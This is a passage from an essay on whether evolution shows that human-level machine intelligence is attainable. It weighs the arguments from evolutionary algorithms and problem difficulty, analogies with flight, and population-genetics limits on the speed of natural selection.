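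It also makes the fifth explanation stronger than Yampolskiy allows. Yampolskiy argues that programs solve problems much as animals solve the problems of their environments, so an obstacle to evolving one should apply to the other. Yet the paper quotes the view that "Computer code is not as robust as genetic code". Changing one random character often stops a program from running, whereas a healthy newborn mouse normally carries several new mutations. The record is therefore strong evidence against evolving ordinary program code by random edits, but weaker evidence about neural networks, because a slight change to one connection usually changes a network's behaviour only slightly.

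Later work has made part of Yampolskiy's observation out of date. Many researchers now have a language model propose the changes to a program, as Stanley and Lehman did at OpenAI. Kumar and colleagues explain that when most possible programs don't work, a search needs some prior information about which changes are worth trying, and that a language model can speed up the search by orders of magnitude. They cite AlphaEvolve, one such system, which has found new results in scheduling, chip design and matrix multiplication. Some of this work would surely take a programmer more than an hour, so people do now evolve non-trivial software.

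They still rely on human help, however, because the language models learned from human code. Core War gives some idea of how much this help matters. Earlier researchers evolved warriors without language models, and a few of the results were among the best in a miniature version of the game, but most of these methods did not scale up to the full version. Yampolskiy's observation still holds for blind mutation.

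### A designed environment

Shulman and Bostrom's reply to much of this is that a simulated world need not closely resemble the one in which our ancestors evolved. Copying nature down to its smallest particles would be infeasible. Robots living in the real world would avoid the need to simulate physics, but might take millions of years to repeat the important steps in evolution. They find it more plausible that an artificial environment quite unlike nature would work better.

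Nothing arranged the Earth to favour intelligence, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Earth were the best place for intelligence to evolve. Animal breeding is a modest precedent, since breeders can produce faster horses by pairing the fastest ones, without recreating the predators that once chased them.

But breeders start with an animal that already runs, and they know what speed is. Shulman and Bostrom's reply assumes that a designer could recognise early progress towards reasoning in creatures that can't yet reason, so it depends on solving the problem of scoring. It also assumes that the designer could leave out most of nature without losing whatever made intelligence useful. If our ancestors became clever mainly by dealing with one another, a world of solitary logic puzzles would leave out the cause, and biologists still disagree about which pressures mattered. Changing the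 environment also doesn't solve Lin's problem, because even perfect tests can't select a design that the encoding can't express.

Ahuja and Schmidt also tried to estimate the least detailed world in which natural selection might produce intelligent life, but made little progress in about 15 hours. They realised that an answer would no longer rest on what evolution had actually needed, only on speculation about what might be enough.

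## The view that evolution shows intelligence is reachable but is the wrong method to copy

A third group sees evolution as evidence that intelligence can be built, but does not want to repeat the process. If engineers can build intelligence another way, most of the sceptics' objections to rerunning evolution no longer matter, because nobody would need to recreate organisms such as owls and parasites.

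### The argument from problem difficulty

Shulman and Bostrom call the reasoning behind this view the argument from problem difficulty. It has the same first two premises as the argument from evolutionary algorithms:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, it was not hard for evolutionary processes to produce human intelligence.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
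4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before too long.

If a search as crude as natural selection found a program that produces intelligence, such programs can't be very rare or well hidden among all possible programs, and a better search should find one too. This argument doesn't require anyone to match the amount of selection in our past, so Shulman and Bostrom turn to it after failing to find an estimate that supports the other argument's premise about computing.

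They are willing to grant the fourth premise, but they warn about the third. Evolution had a planet and billions of years, while engineers have laboratories and perhaps a few decades, so a problem that was not hard for evolution may still be hard for engineers. An advocate must believe that engineers are good enough at solving problems to make up the difference, and the evidence for that has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. But an advocate who expects engineers to solve even problems that blind evolution would find extremely difficult has no need to appeal to evolution.

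In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) gives a shorter version: evolution produced human-level intelligence; if evolution produced it, then we can produce AI before long; so, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long. "AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. Defeaters are things like a nuclear war or a decision not to build AI, which would stop people from using this ability.

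Chalmers then adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Before this change, a critic could accept that evolution produced intelligence but say that it needed supernatural help or enormous luck, so engineers might not be able to do the same. Such a critic now has to reject the first premise openly. But the second premise still goes directly from what evolution did to what engineers can do, which is the step that worried Shulman and Bostrom.

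Chalmers lists artificial evolution as one possible route, alongside machine learning, simulating a brain neuron by neuron, and writing the program directly. Of these, Chalmers thought only direct programming was unlikely to succeed. Anyone who prefers another method to rerunning evolution therefore needs a further reason.

### The comparison with flight

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) compared the search for machine intelligence to the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Within a few decades of their first successes, people surpassed biological flight without copying flapping wings or the evolutionary process that produced them.

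Moravec argued mainly that AI researchers lacked computing power. He thought their computers were up to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks such as seeing, and he compared the researchers to people trying to fly with steam engines. With a weak engine, flight is very difficult, but with a strong enough one even a roof shingle will fly, and designers can improve the wings later from experience. Faster computers would similarly let researchers try many crude schemes and improve the ones that worked.

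Some thought AI was held back more by software than by processing power. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), from the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, a critic doubted that the AI ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times the processing power, but thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. Chalmers also considered software the bigger bottleneck, and wrote in 2010 that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. Moravec had hoped for human equivalence perhaps by the 1980s, which was far too early. As with birds and human flight, a natural example showed that the goal was possible, but not what people lacked or how long they would take to reach it.

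Copying evolution would have been the wrong way to achieve flight, since engineers could build a useful aeroplane without understanding everything a bird does. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* sets out the good case that someone could have made for it before the first aeroplanes. Birds could soar for long distances without flapping and steer without crashing, and nobody knew how. Evolution had taken billions of generations to produce them, so perhaps engineers would have to evolve a large population of flying machines, adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes.

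I think the comparison with flight shows less about intelligence than its popularity suggests. People building flying machines could recognise early success because they could see whether a machine stayed up, but people still disagree about how to measure intelligence. Flight is also a favourable example, because engineers still can't build a self-replicating organism from raw materials, although evolution produces such organisms all the time.

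Moravec also argued more generally that if nature evolved something, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task", because the same arithmetic limits both nature and engineers. Suppose a device has 20 parts and each part could take 10 forms. There are 10^20 combinations, too many for anyone to test. But if a designer first perfects five units of four parts each, there are only 10^4 combinations per unit, or 50,000 in all, plus the work of fitting the units together. The result will probably be less efficient than the best possible design, but the designer can reach it. Evolution also had to work in stages, from proteins to cells to organs, so whatever it produced must be reachable in stages.

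This is a decent reason to think some path to intelligence exists. It doesn't show that nature's stages would make sense to an engineer, or that an engineer would recognise a good early stage. Recognising one was also the difficulty with breeding clever bacteria.

### Selection has no foresight

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a reason to prefer design. Selection can't favour a change for benefits that will only come later. Suppose a gene makes mice dig a storage chamber in their burrows, which helps only if they also hoard seeds. If hoarding is rare, the chamber is nearly always empty and selection barely spreads the gene. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only alongside a second gene that 1 per cent of the population carries, so its average advantage is 0.05 per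 cent. The second gene has to become common for some other reason before the first gives much of an advantage, and a complex organ may need a long series of such steps, each taking many generations.

A programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. People can make one part because they plan to add another that needs it, and they can change several parts at once to keep the whole working. They can also learn from a single failed test and go straight to the likely fault, as Turing had hoped an experimenter would. When someone has a good idea, others can copy it the same day, whereas an improvement in snake venom isn't passed on to foxes.

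Yudkowsky concludes that human designers can learn little about design from natural selection. Moravec was less dismissive, writing in a later essay on the website Edge that human foresight and culture take bigger and quicker steps than blind evolution, but that trial and error will do where insight fails.

Foresight helps only if the designer knows roughly what the later parts will be. A programmer who can build a mechanism in an afternoon already understands it, but nobody has understood intelligence well enough to design it part by part. In the most successful AI systems, people designed the networks and chose the training data, but gradient descent set the billions of numbers inside them. Like evolution, gradient descent has no foresight, since each step only reduces the model's current error. But it calculates each adjustment, so it doesn't depend on lucky mutations. The history of AI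 therefore supports Yudkowsky's low opinion of mutation and selection, but not the idea that intelligence would come from engineers planning its parts in advance.

### Learning within a lifetime

Copying evolution may also mean copying the wrong process. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) treats human abilities as the product of two processes that run at different speeds. The slow, outer process is natural selection, which changes the genome slightly each generation. It built the brain's machinery for learning, along with drives such as hunger and curiosity. The fast, inner process is learning, which supplies most of what a person knows.

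Nearly everything most animals learn disappears when they die. Humans use culture to pass on part of what they learn, so each generation starts with better material to learn from.

Pope roughly estimates the difference. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genome. The inputs are guesses, and the calculation assumes that one update to a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection. But even if the guesses were wrong by a factor of a thousand, culture would still advance much faster.

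Pope was arguing against the prediction, called the sharp left turn, that an AI's abilities will suddenly outpace the process that trained it, as human abilities outpaced evolution. Pope replies that this happened to humans because evolution was so wasteful. It ran billions of learning steps for each step of selection and then discarded the learner. No sensible developer would train AI this way, because developers get more from a given amount of computing by training one large model than by training millions of tiny ones and breeding from the best.

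This bears on Clune's proposal, in which a slow outer loop produces learners and a fast inner loop trains them. Pope points out that researchers have tried two-loop methods, and that the results are discouraging for using much more computing in one loop than in the other. One well-known method looked for good initial settings for a network and used 10 to 40 times as much computing in its inner loop as in its outer one. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop's work and got about the same performance. Clune could answer that these experiments were tiny compared with evolution, and that an outer loop might become useful only after a very long run.

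Pope's account makes the engineer's task look easier in one respect, because an engineer with a good learning method and plenty of data could let the system learn most of what it needs to know. But the account leaves open how hard it is to find a good learner. Mice also learn but have never developed science, so the difficult part may have been whatever selection did to our ancestors' brains before culture took off.

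### A test from mathematics

By late 2026, models trained mainly by gradient descent had solved some famous open problems in mathematics. An early example concerns a question that Paul Erdős asked in 1946: if you place n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A cleverly rescaled grid does better, with about

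n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, the second term in the exponent shrinks towards zero, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, and for decades most mathematicians believed this.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) unit-distance pairs, where δ is positive and stays the same as n grows. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The older construction uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems, whose extra symmetries create many more unit distances. It was a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI hadn't trained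 specifically for mathematics.

Bigger results followed in August, when OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions or major progress on ten more long-standing problems, using about $2,000 of computing at the company's prices. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

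This is the kind of outside evidence that Shulman and Bostrom said the third premise needed. In less than a century of work on computers, and without rerunning evolution, engineers produced mathematical reasoning that went beyond what the best human mathematicians had managed on these problems. But the evidence also makes the evolutionary argument less useful, because people can now judge what engineers can build by looking at what they have built, without reasoning from the human brain.

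Mathematics is a favourable test because the problems are precise and others can check the proofs. Human-like intelligence also includes many abilities that proofs don't test, such as looking after a child or finding one's way around an unfamiliar town. Nobody has put comparable money or computing into evolving a mind, so simulated evolution has not had the same chance to succeed.

### Human records

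The models learned from an enormous amount of writing by people, whose brains evolved. Sceptics can fairly say that the engineers took a short cut by using what evolution had already produced.

The mathematical results show how much the models inherited. Specialists already knew the number theory in the unit-distance proof well, though its connection to geometry surprised them. In *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, a critic found that a passage in another OpenAI proof resembled a decade-old paper, and concluded that the paper was "surely used in training its models". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports an early reaction from the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that Alpöge's proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge also guided Claude for months. Anthropic described an earlier result of Claude's, on the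 Riemann zeta function, as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

In Pope's terms, natural selection had to produce a capable learner before there was any culture for it to learn from, whereas AI developers already had the culture and built learners to fit it. Gradient descent doesn't always need human examples, since programs have mastered Go by playing only against themselves. But people gave those programs the rules and specified what counted as winning.

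Defenders of the engineering view can reply that a method may use whatever exists. Aeroplanes burn fuel made from the remains of ancient organisms, but they still fly. Similarly, we consider mathematicians intelligent even though they depend on what others wrote down and would not prove theorems about number systems if they had grown up without language or teachers.

I find this reply convincing on whether engineers can build intelligent machines, but less convincing on how hard intelligence is to find without other minds to learn from. Mathematicians learn from what earlier people wrote, whereas our early ancestors had no writing to learn from and their descendants still came to produce it. A fairer comparison with evolution would be to train models without any human writing, let them teach their successors, and see whether they ever build up a body of knowledge of their own.

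## Whether natural selection optimises, and how fast it works

People who want to rerun evolution and people who would rather design a mind both treat natural selection as a search for better organisms, and differ mainly over how well it searches. Biologists disagree about whether selection reliably improves anything. Ecologists who study animal behaviour usually assume that it does, so they work out which behaviour would leave the most offspring and expect animals to behave that way. Population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, mostly doubt that their theory supports this assumption. If the geneticists are right, engineers can't treat our evolutionary past as a known amount of optimisation and try to match it.

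### Four meanings of "maximising fitness"

In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2016) separates four claims that biologists often conflate. Each claim concerns either the average fitness of a population or the fitness of each individual in it, and either where evolution stops or which way it is heading. Evolution stops at an equilibrium, where gene frequencies no longer change, and the equilibrium is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance.

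| | Where evolution stops | Which way it heads |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness of the population | MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | MAX-B: selection reliably pushes mean fitness up |
| Fitness of each individual | MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every individual has the fittest available phenotype | MAX-D: selection reliably pushes the population towards that state |

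MAX-A and MAX-B come from Wright's fitness landscape, in which populations climb towards peaks. Neither implies the other. For example, a population might climb steadily but stop before reaching a peak. MAX-C and MAX-D come from the way ecologists often treat an animal as if it were choosing the best available strategy. This doesn't require the animal to think, so it also works for plants, which can have the best leaf angle.

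All four claims are true in the simplest cases. If a gene for sharp hearing always helps a mouse, regardless of its other genes and what the other mice are like, the gene spreads, mean fitness rises, and the change stops when every mouse hears well. When one of those conditions fails, some of the claims can be false while others are still true.

### Sickle cells and defectors

One allele (version) of a human haemoglobin gene protects people who inherit a single copy against malaria. People who inherit two copies get sickle-cell anaemia. Suppose fitness is 0.85 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0.1 with two. People without the allele then fall 0.15 short of the best, and people with two copies fall 0.9 short. The allele's frequency settles at

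q = 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.9) ≈ 0.14

Below 14 per cent, nearly everyone who has the allele has only one copy, so it spreads. Above 14 per cent, too many people have two, and it declines. Mean fitness at the balance point is about 0.87, which is higher than at any other frequency, so this case fits MAX-A and MAX-B. It does not fit MAX-C or MAX-D. If people mate at random, only 24.5 per cent of newborns have exactly one copy, while 73.5 per cent have none and 2 per cent have two. So about three quarters of individuals are not the fittest type, and the population stays that way because parents with one copy each can't guarantee their children the same combination.

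A prisoner's dilemma gives the opposite result. Two animals meet, and each either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Let these payoffs be numbers of offspring, and let the offspring behave like their parents. If a share x of the population cooperates and animals meet at random, then on average:

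- a cooperator gets 3x
- a defector gets 1 + 4x
- the whole population gets 1 + 3x − x²

A defector does better than a cooperator at every value of x, so defectors spread until nobody cooperates. Mean payoff falls throughout, from 3 to 1. Harmful mutations and bad luck played no part in this, so MAX-A and MAX-B fail. MAX-C holds in a weak sense. Once everyone defects, an animal that switched to cooperating would get 0 instead of 1, so each is doing the best it can given what the others do. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

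Selection is frequency-dependent when a type's fitness depends on how common the various types are. Birch concludes from over fifty years of work that under such selection mean fitness does not reliably increase and rarely ends at a maximum. In some models, the population even moves to a point where the common type has the lowest fitness. For example, if nearly all mice eat medium-sized seeds, a mouse that prefers any other size finds more food, and the population may split into eaters of small seeds and eaters of large ones.

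Coevolution makes this kind of selection hard to avoid, so theory gives the least reason to expect mean fitness to rise in worlds full of rivals, which sceptics think a rerun of evolution would need. Abilities may still improve in such worlds. For example, mice could hear better every century but leave no more offspring than before, because owls had become quieter.

### Combinations that recombination breaks up

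Mean fitness can fall even when no individual's fitness depends on other individuals. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran published a model with two genes in which mean fitness decreases over time and the population settles far from any fitness peak. Moran took this to discredit the whole idea of a fitness landscape.

A simpler example shows the cause. Suppose mice do well with either long legs and large muscles or short legs and small muscles. Mice of either matched type have a fitness of 1, and mismatched mice have a fitness of 0.6. Half the population is of each matched type. If they mate at random, half of all matings pair unlike parents, and if the genes for legs and muscles are inherited independently, half the young from those matings are mismatched. (This ignores that mice carry two copies of each gene.) A quarter of the next generation is therefore mismatched, and mean fitness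 falls from 1 to 0.9. It falls because selection favoured the genes for their effects in the parents' combinations, and mating breaks up some of those combinations.

Crossover can break up a good string in a genetic algorithm in the same way, but the algorithm can protect its best strings by copying them unchanged into the next generation (elitism), which a sexual species cannot do.

### Fisher's theorem

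In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which looks like a proof of MAX-B. For separate generations it reads

Δ_F W̄ = σ²_A / W̄

W̄ is the population's mean fitness. σ²_A is the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part of the variation in fitness that comes from the separate average effects of alleles. A variance is never negative, so the left side is never negative.

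On the old reading, that quantity is the whole change in mean fitness, so mean fitness can never fall. The prisoner's dilemma shows this is false. Fisher had constructed a counterexample himself, which suggests he meant something else. In 1972 George Price proposed a new reading that makes the theorem exactly true. On his reading, the left side is only a partial change, the amount by which mean fitness would change if gene frequencies moved as they really do but every allele kept its old average effect.

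The prisoner's dilemma can serve as a test. Half the animals start out cooperating, and all reproduce by copying themselves, so offspring inherit all the variation in fitness. Cooperators average 1.5 offspring and defectors 3, so the mean is 2.25 and the variance is 0.5625. The theorem gives a gain of 0.5625 / 2.25 = 0.25. In the next generation one third of the animals cooperate, and if both types had kept their old fitness, the mean would be 2.5, as the theorem correctly implies. But defectors now have fewer cooperators to exploit, and cooperators have fewer partners. The defectors' average drops to 2.33 and the cooperators' to 1, so the actual mean is 1.89, a fall of 0.36.

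Defenders of MAX-B could say that the 0.25 is selection's own contribution and that something else caused the loss. Birch, following the mathematician Warren Ewens, rejects this. In the example, selection reduced the number of cooperators, which made everyone worse off, so selection caused the loss as well.

The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested that the partial change is what selection would achieve in a constant environment. This requires "environment" to include the population's gene frequencies, which selection alters whenever it acts. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, accept that the resulting "tendency" for mean fitness to increase need not be realised. The tendency is therefore of little use for predicting whether a population will improve.

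### What Grafen's links prove

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to justify the ecologists' way of thinking directly, by connecting equations for gene frequencies with the mathematics economists use for rational choice. Grafen takes a set of available phenotypes and asks which of them gives an individual the highest expected fitness. Two further ideas connect this to genetics. There is scope for selection if some possible gene, real or imaginary, would change in frequency. There is potential for positive selection if some available phenotype would spread if it were present. Grafen then proves four links:

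1. If every individual has the best phenotype, there is neither scope nor potential.
2. If every individual falls short equally, there is no scope, but there is potential.
3. If individuals differ in success, there is scope, and each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with success.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual has the best phenotype.

The proofs assume fair inheritance and no mutation, and the original version also left out social behaviour. Grafen later extended them to social animals by using inclusive fitness, which also counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction.

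Birch accepts the links but denies that they establish MAX-C or MAX-D, because the state that Grafen's links describe is not the state in which evolution stops. If everyone in a population has exactly one copy of the sickle-cell allele, everyone has the best phenotype, so there is neither scope nor potential for selection. Yet half of the next generation will be born with no copies or two. The 14 per cent equilibrium, on the other hand, is stable, although individuals there differ greatly in fitness.

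The links don't guarantee progress either. In some populations, as in rock-paper-scissors, each type beats one rival and loses to another. Genes associated with success spread at every step, as the third link requires, but the population keeps cycling through the same types.

Ecologists assume that development allows a wide range of phenotypes and that genetics rarely stops the best one from taking over. Okasha and Paternotte also argue that Grafen's links would still be true if both assumptions were badly wrong, so they can't be evidence for either. The better evidence is that ecologists who make these assumptions often correctly predict what animals do.

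### The streetcar

Another defence of MAX-C relies on long timescales. The theoretical biologist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. Genetic constraints can hold a population at a temporary stop, but new mutations eventually overcome them. Hammerstein argues that the population is at a Nash equilibrium when it reaches the final stop.

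The 14 per cent sickle-cell equilibrium would be a temporary stop if a mutation produced an allele that protected every carrier from malaria without causing anaemia. Its carriers would have a fitness of 1 in a population averaging 0.87, an advantage of about 15 per cent, and the allele could spread until everyone had it. But the mutation has to occur first, and malaria has to remain a danger while the allele spreads. Neither can be predicted from theory. A species that has recently changed its way of life is more likely to be at a temporary stop, and our ancestors changed theirs a good deal in the last two million years.

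Birch recommends that biologists stop looking for a universal law and instead ask, for each trait, whether the special conditions for maximisation held. He also argues that if a trait is close to the best available, as some are, those conditions probably held while it evolved, and biologists can look for signs of them.

This conclusion also seems right for the debate about simulated evolution. Natural selection optimised some traits over some periods, but no theorem establishes that intelligence was one of them. An engineer can meet some of the conditions for optimisation by using a fixed test and scoring each candidate independently of its rivals. The engineer still needs useful mutations to occur and inheritance to keep good combinations together for long enough.

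### How fast one mutation spreads

Even when selection favours a mutation, the mutation will probably disappear. It starts in a single individual, and an owl may eat that mouse however well it hears. Suppose carriers leave on average 1 + s times as many offspring as others, in a population of N. The essay on Read the Sequences gives two standard approximations:

- chance that the mutation eventually spreads to everyone ≈ 2s
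- generations it then takes ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

A mutation with an advantage of 3 per cent in a population of 500,000 has a 6 per cent chance of spreading to the whole population. If it does, it takes 875 generations, which for humans is about 22,000 years. Population size makes little difference to the time. In a population of 100,000, the same mutation would need 768 generations.

Waiting for a successful mutation can take longer than its spread. With one copying error per hundred million DNA bases, a particular mutation appears about once in 100 generations in a population of a million. If it has a 6 per cent chance of spreading each time, it will need to appear about 17 times on average, which takes some 1,700 generations. A 3 per cent advantage is also large. When s is much smaller than 1/N, random changes in gene frequency overwhelm selection, and the mutation is hardly more likely to spread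 than a useless one. Geneticists often put the effective size of the ancestral human population at about 10,000, so advantages well below one in 10,000 would have had little effect on which mutations spread.

Two million years is about 80,000 human generations. If each mutation had to finish spreading before the next could start, there would be time for only about 90 mutations that take 875 generations each. Sex removes that restriction. Neher, Shraiman and Fisher (2011) explain in *Rate of Adaptation in Large Sexual Populations* that sexual reproduction can bring together good mutations that arose in different individuals, whereas an asexual population can combine two good mutations only if both arise in the same line of descent.

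Mutations that spread at the same time still interfere with one another, particularly when close together on a chromosome. *Limits to the rate of adaptive substitution in sexual populations* estimates that this interference limits adaptive substitutions to about one per centimorgan every 200 generations. A centimorgan is a stretch of chromosome that recombination breaks about once in 100 transmissions. The human genome is roughly 3,500 centimorgans long, so this limit would allow about 17 substitutions per generation. Over 80,000 generations, that would be well over a million, which is more useful mutations than anyone thinks were available.

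### One bit per generation

Counting mutations gives trivial and important changes equal weight, so some theorists measure evolution in bits of information instead. One bit rules out half of the possibilities. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, the geneticist Motoo Kimura (1961) defined genetic information by how unlikely chance would be to produce it. If selection determines which of the four DNA bases occupies a position, it adds two bits.

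Kimura argued that a population has to pay for this information with deaths or failures to breed. While a better allele replaces a worse one, individuals with the worse allele leave fewer offspring, and the loss of fitness involved is the substitutional load, L. The year before, Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, had given the rate at which information accumulates as

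H = L / ln 2 bits per generation

With L = 0.199, meaning that selection removes roughly 18 per cent of the population's reproduction, H is about 0.29 bits. Kimura estimated a total of around 10^8 bits, or 12 megabytes, over the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began. He inferred L, rather than measuring it, from J. B. S. Haldane's estimate that evolution replaces one gene every 300 generations and from a hypothesis of his own that species evolve to keep their total load low.

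In 1995 Robert Worden derived a similar limit for the phenotype, and he restated it in Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*. Worden counts information by how far selection has narrowed the range of a trait. If a species goes from an even mixture of blue and brown eyes to all blue, it gains one bit. If its body weights come to vary half as much, it gains another. When each pair of parents has n offspring on average, the long-term gain is at most about

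log2(n / 2) bits per generation

A pair with four offspring needs only two to survive to replace itself, so selection can reject half of the young, which gives one bit. Sixteen offspring give three bits. This is the total for the whole species across all its traits, so selection for better immunity leaves fewer bits for better brains. Worden concedes that the derivation was not rigorous.

### Sex and the square root

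In 1999 the physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer. His model is essentially the ones-counting task, but a genome of G positions, each good or bad, replaces the string of bits. In every generation the population doubles, and then the less fit half dies.

If genomes have G = 10,000 bits set at random, individuals average 5,000 good positions, with a standard deviation of 50. Removing the half with the fewest good positions raises the average by about 40. If the survivors only copied themselves, selection would soon run out of differences to act on, and progress would depend on new mutations, at roughly one bit per generation. Recombination keeps recreating differences by mixing the survivors' genomes, so a gain of similar size can follow in the next generation. In general, the gain per generation is of the order of √G, which could mean 10,000 bits for a genome of 10^8 bits.

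Worden replies that MacKay never properly defined the information and that the additive rule for fitness is absurd. The first complaint is partly fair. Gaining 40 good positions adds fewer than 40 bits at first, because each position has only become slightly more likely to be good. But once all 10,000 positions are good, the population has 10,000 bits by Kimura's definition, and at MacKay's rate reaching that point takes a few hundred generations.

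The second complaint is stronger. A protein works only if it folds correctly, and its folding is nothing like a sum of separate contributions from its parts. A chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails. Worden adds that nerve cells of one type in a brain have to connect to the right other types, so a single wrong detail can ruin the design. MacKay's model also implies that a genome of 10^8 bits would run out of possible improvements in about 10,000 generations, and no known species has done this.

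Still, Worden overstates the case in saying that fitness must at least be a product of many terms, because a product behaves almost exactly like a sum when each term is close to 1. Two improvements of 1 per cent, for example, give 2.01 per cent when multiplied and 2 per cent when added. Additivity is a bad model for the evolution of a new enzyme but a reasonable one for traits such as height, where many genes each have a tiny effect.

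Worden also says he can think of no way for sex to speed up the spread of a fitter type through a population. In his example, a fish needs 40 bits to build a new sense organ and acquires them in ten stages, each giving a 2 per cent advantage. Each stage takes about 130 generations, so the whole process takes 1,300, at a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. This assumes that each stage must finish before the next can start. Worden is right that sex can't help much in that case, but when improvements are independent, sex lets them all spread at the same time, even though none of them spreads faster.

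### A ceiling that depends on population size

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They imagine running the same evolution many times, with selection and without it. The more the outcomes differ between the two sets of runs, the more information selection has put in. For each generation, they show that

information gained ≤ k × N × C

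N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction or 2 when selection acts on both parents. C is the cost of selection, which measures in bits how unequally individuals reproduce. If half the population have equal numbers of offspring and the other half have none, C is 1.

This ceiling is about N times higher than those of Kimura and Worden, and the difference comes from how strong the selection is. Suppose a useful mutation appears in one member of a population of 100. Selection could make it universal at once by preventing all the others from breeding. The mutation would eventually take over by chance alone one time in 100, so the gain is log2(100), or 6.6 bits. C is also 6.6, so selection gains one bit per unit of C, as in the older limits. Weak selection leaves the mutation's path mostly to chance and slightly changes the odds of where it ends up. It is far more efficient,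 gaining up to N bits per unit of C.

Weak selection does very little to any one gene, so it can build something only by acting on many genes at once. In one of the simulations, 40 individuals had 1,000 genes affecting a single trait, and each helpful allele gave a 1 per cent advantage. Selection maintained less than a tenth of a bit of information at each gene but 88 bits in the trait as a whole, while individuals differed very little in how much they reproduced. Very strong selection maintained less information than moderate selection, because the population lost variation it could have used later.

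For humans, the researchers assume an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03 bits. Selection could then add at most 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the genome in a million generations. They don't believe this happened, because some selection was surely strong and therefore wasteful, and environmental changes would have reversed some of the gains. Their theorem also doesn't refute Worden's best point, because recombination can do harm when an adaptation depends on a particular combination of genes.

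In a genetic algorithm, a programmer can double the ceiling by doubling the population size, N, but this also doubles the amount of testing, because each individual is another candidate to test.

### A limit that failed its test

In 2007 Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much information selection could maintain in a genome against copying errors. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* starts from the principle of "one mutation, one death", meaning that each new harmful mutation eventually causes one death. A very harmful mutation kills its first carrier, while a slightly harmful one spreads to many carriers before it kills one. Assuming about one bit of selection per generation and one error per 10^8 bases, Yudkowsky concluded that mammals could maintain no more than 10^8 meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes.

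Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the result, and its output didn't match. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* explains that the result was flawed because one death can remove several mutations. Sexual reproduction gives some individuals more harmful mutations than others, and those individuals are the most likely to die. If the average individual carries M harmful mutations, the better and worse halves of the population differ by about √M, so removing the worse half takes out about √M mutations per head instead of one. The amount of information selection can maintain then grows with the inverse square of the error rate. At one error in 10^8 bases, that gives 10^16 bases, millions of times more than the human genome has.

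That calculation is too generous, since it assumes that selection removes the less fit half perfectly, but it was enough to refute the 25-megabyte limit. Limits of the older kind still roughly apply to asexual species. Hledík and colleagues cite a result that such species can't maintain more than about ln(N) divided by the error rate, however strong the selection.

The failure doesn't show that our genome contains more than 25 megabytes of useful information. Yudkowsky still thought that gains of around one bit per generation fitted the pace of evolution in the fossil record better than gains of thousands of bits.

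### Two million years of brain growth

The human brain grew most in the last two million years. Worden counts this period as 10,000 generations, which would make each generation 200 years long. At 25 years per generation, there were about 80,000 generations. The different limits allow very different totals over that time.

| Basis | Bits per generation | Total over 80,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
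| Kimura's estimate | 0.29 | about 23,000 |
| One bit per generation | 1 | 80,000 |
| The human example of Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 48 million |

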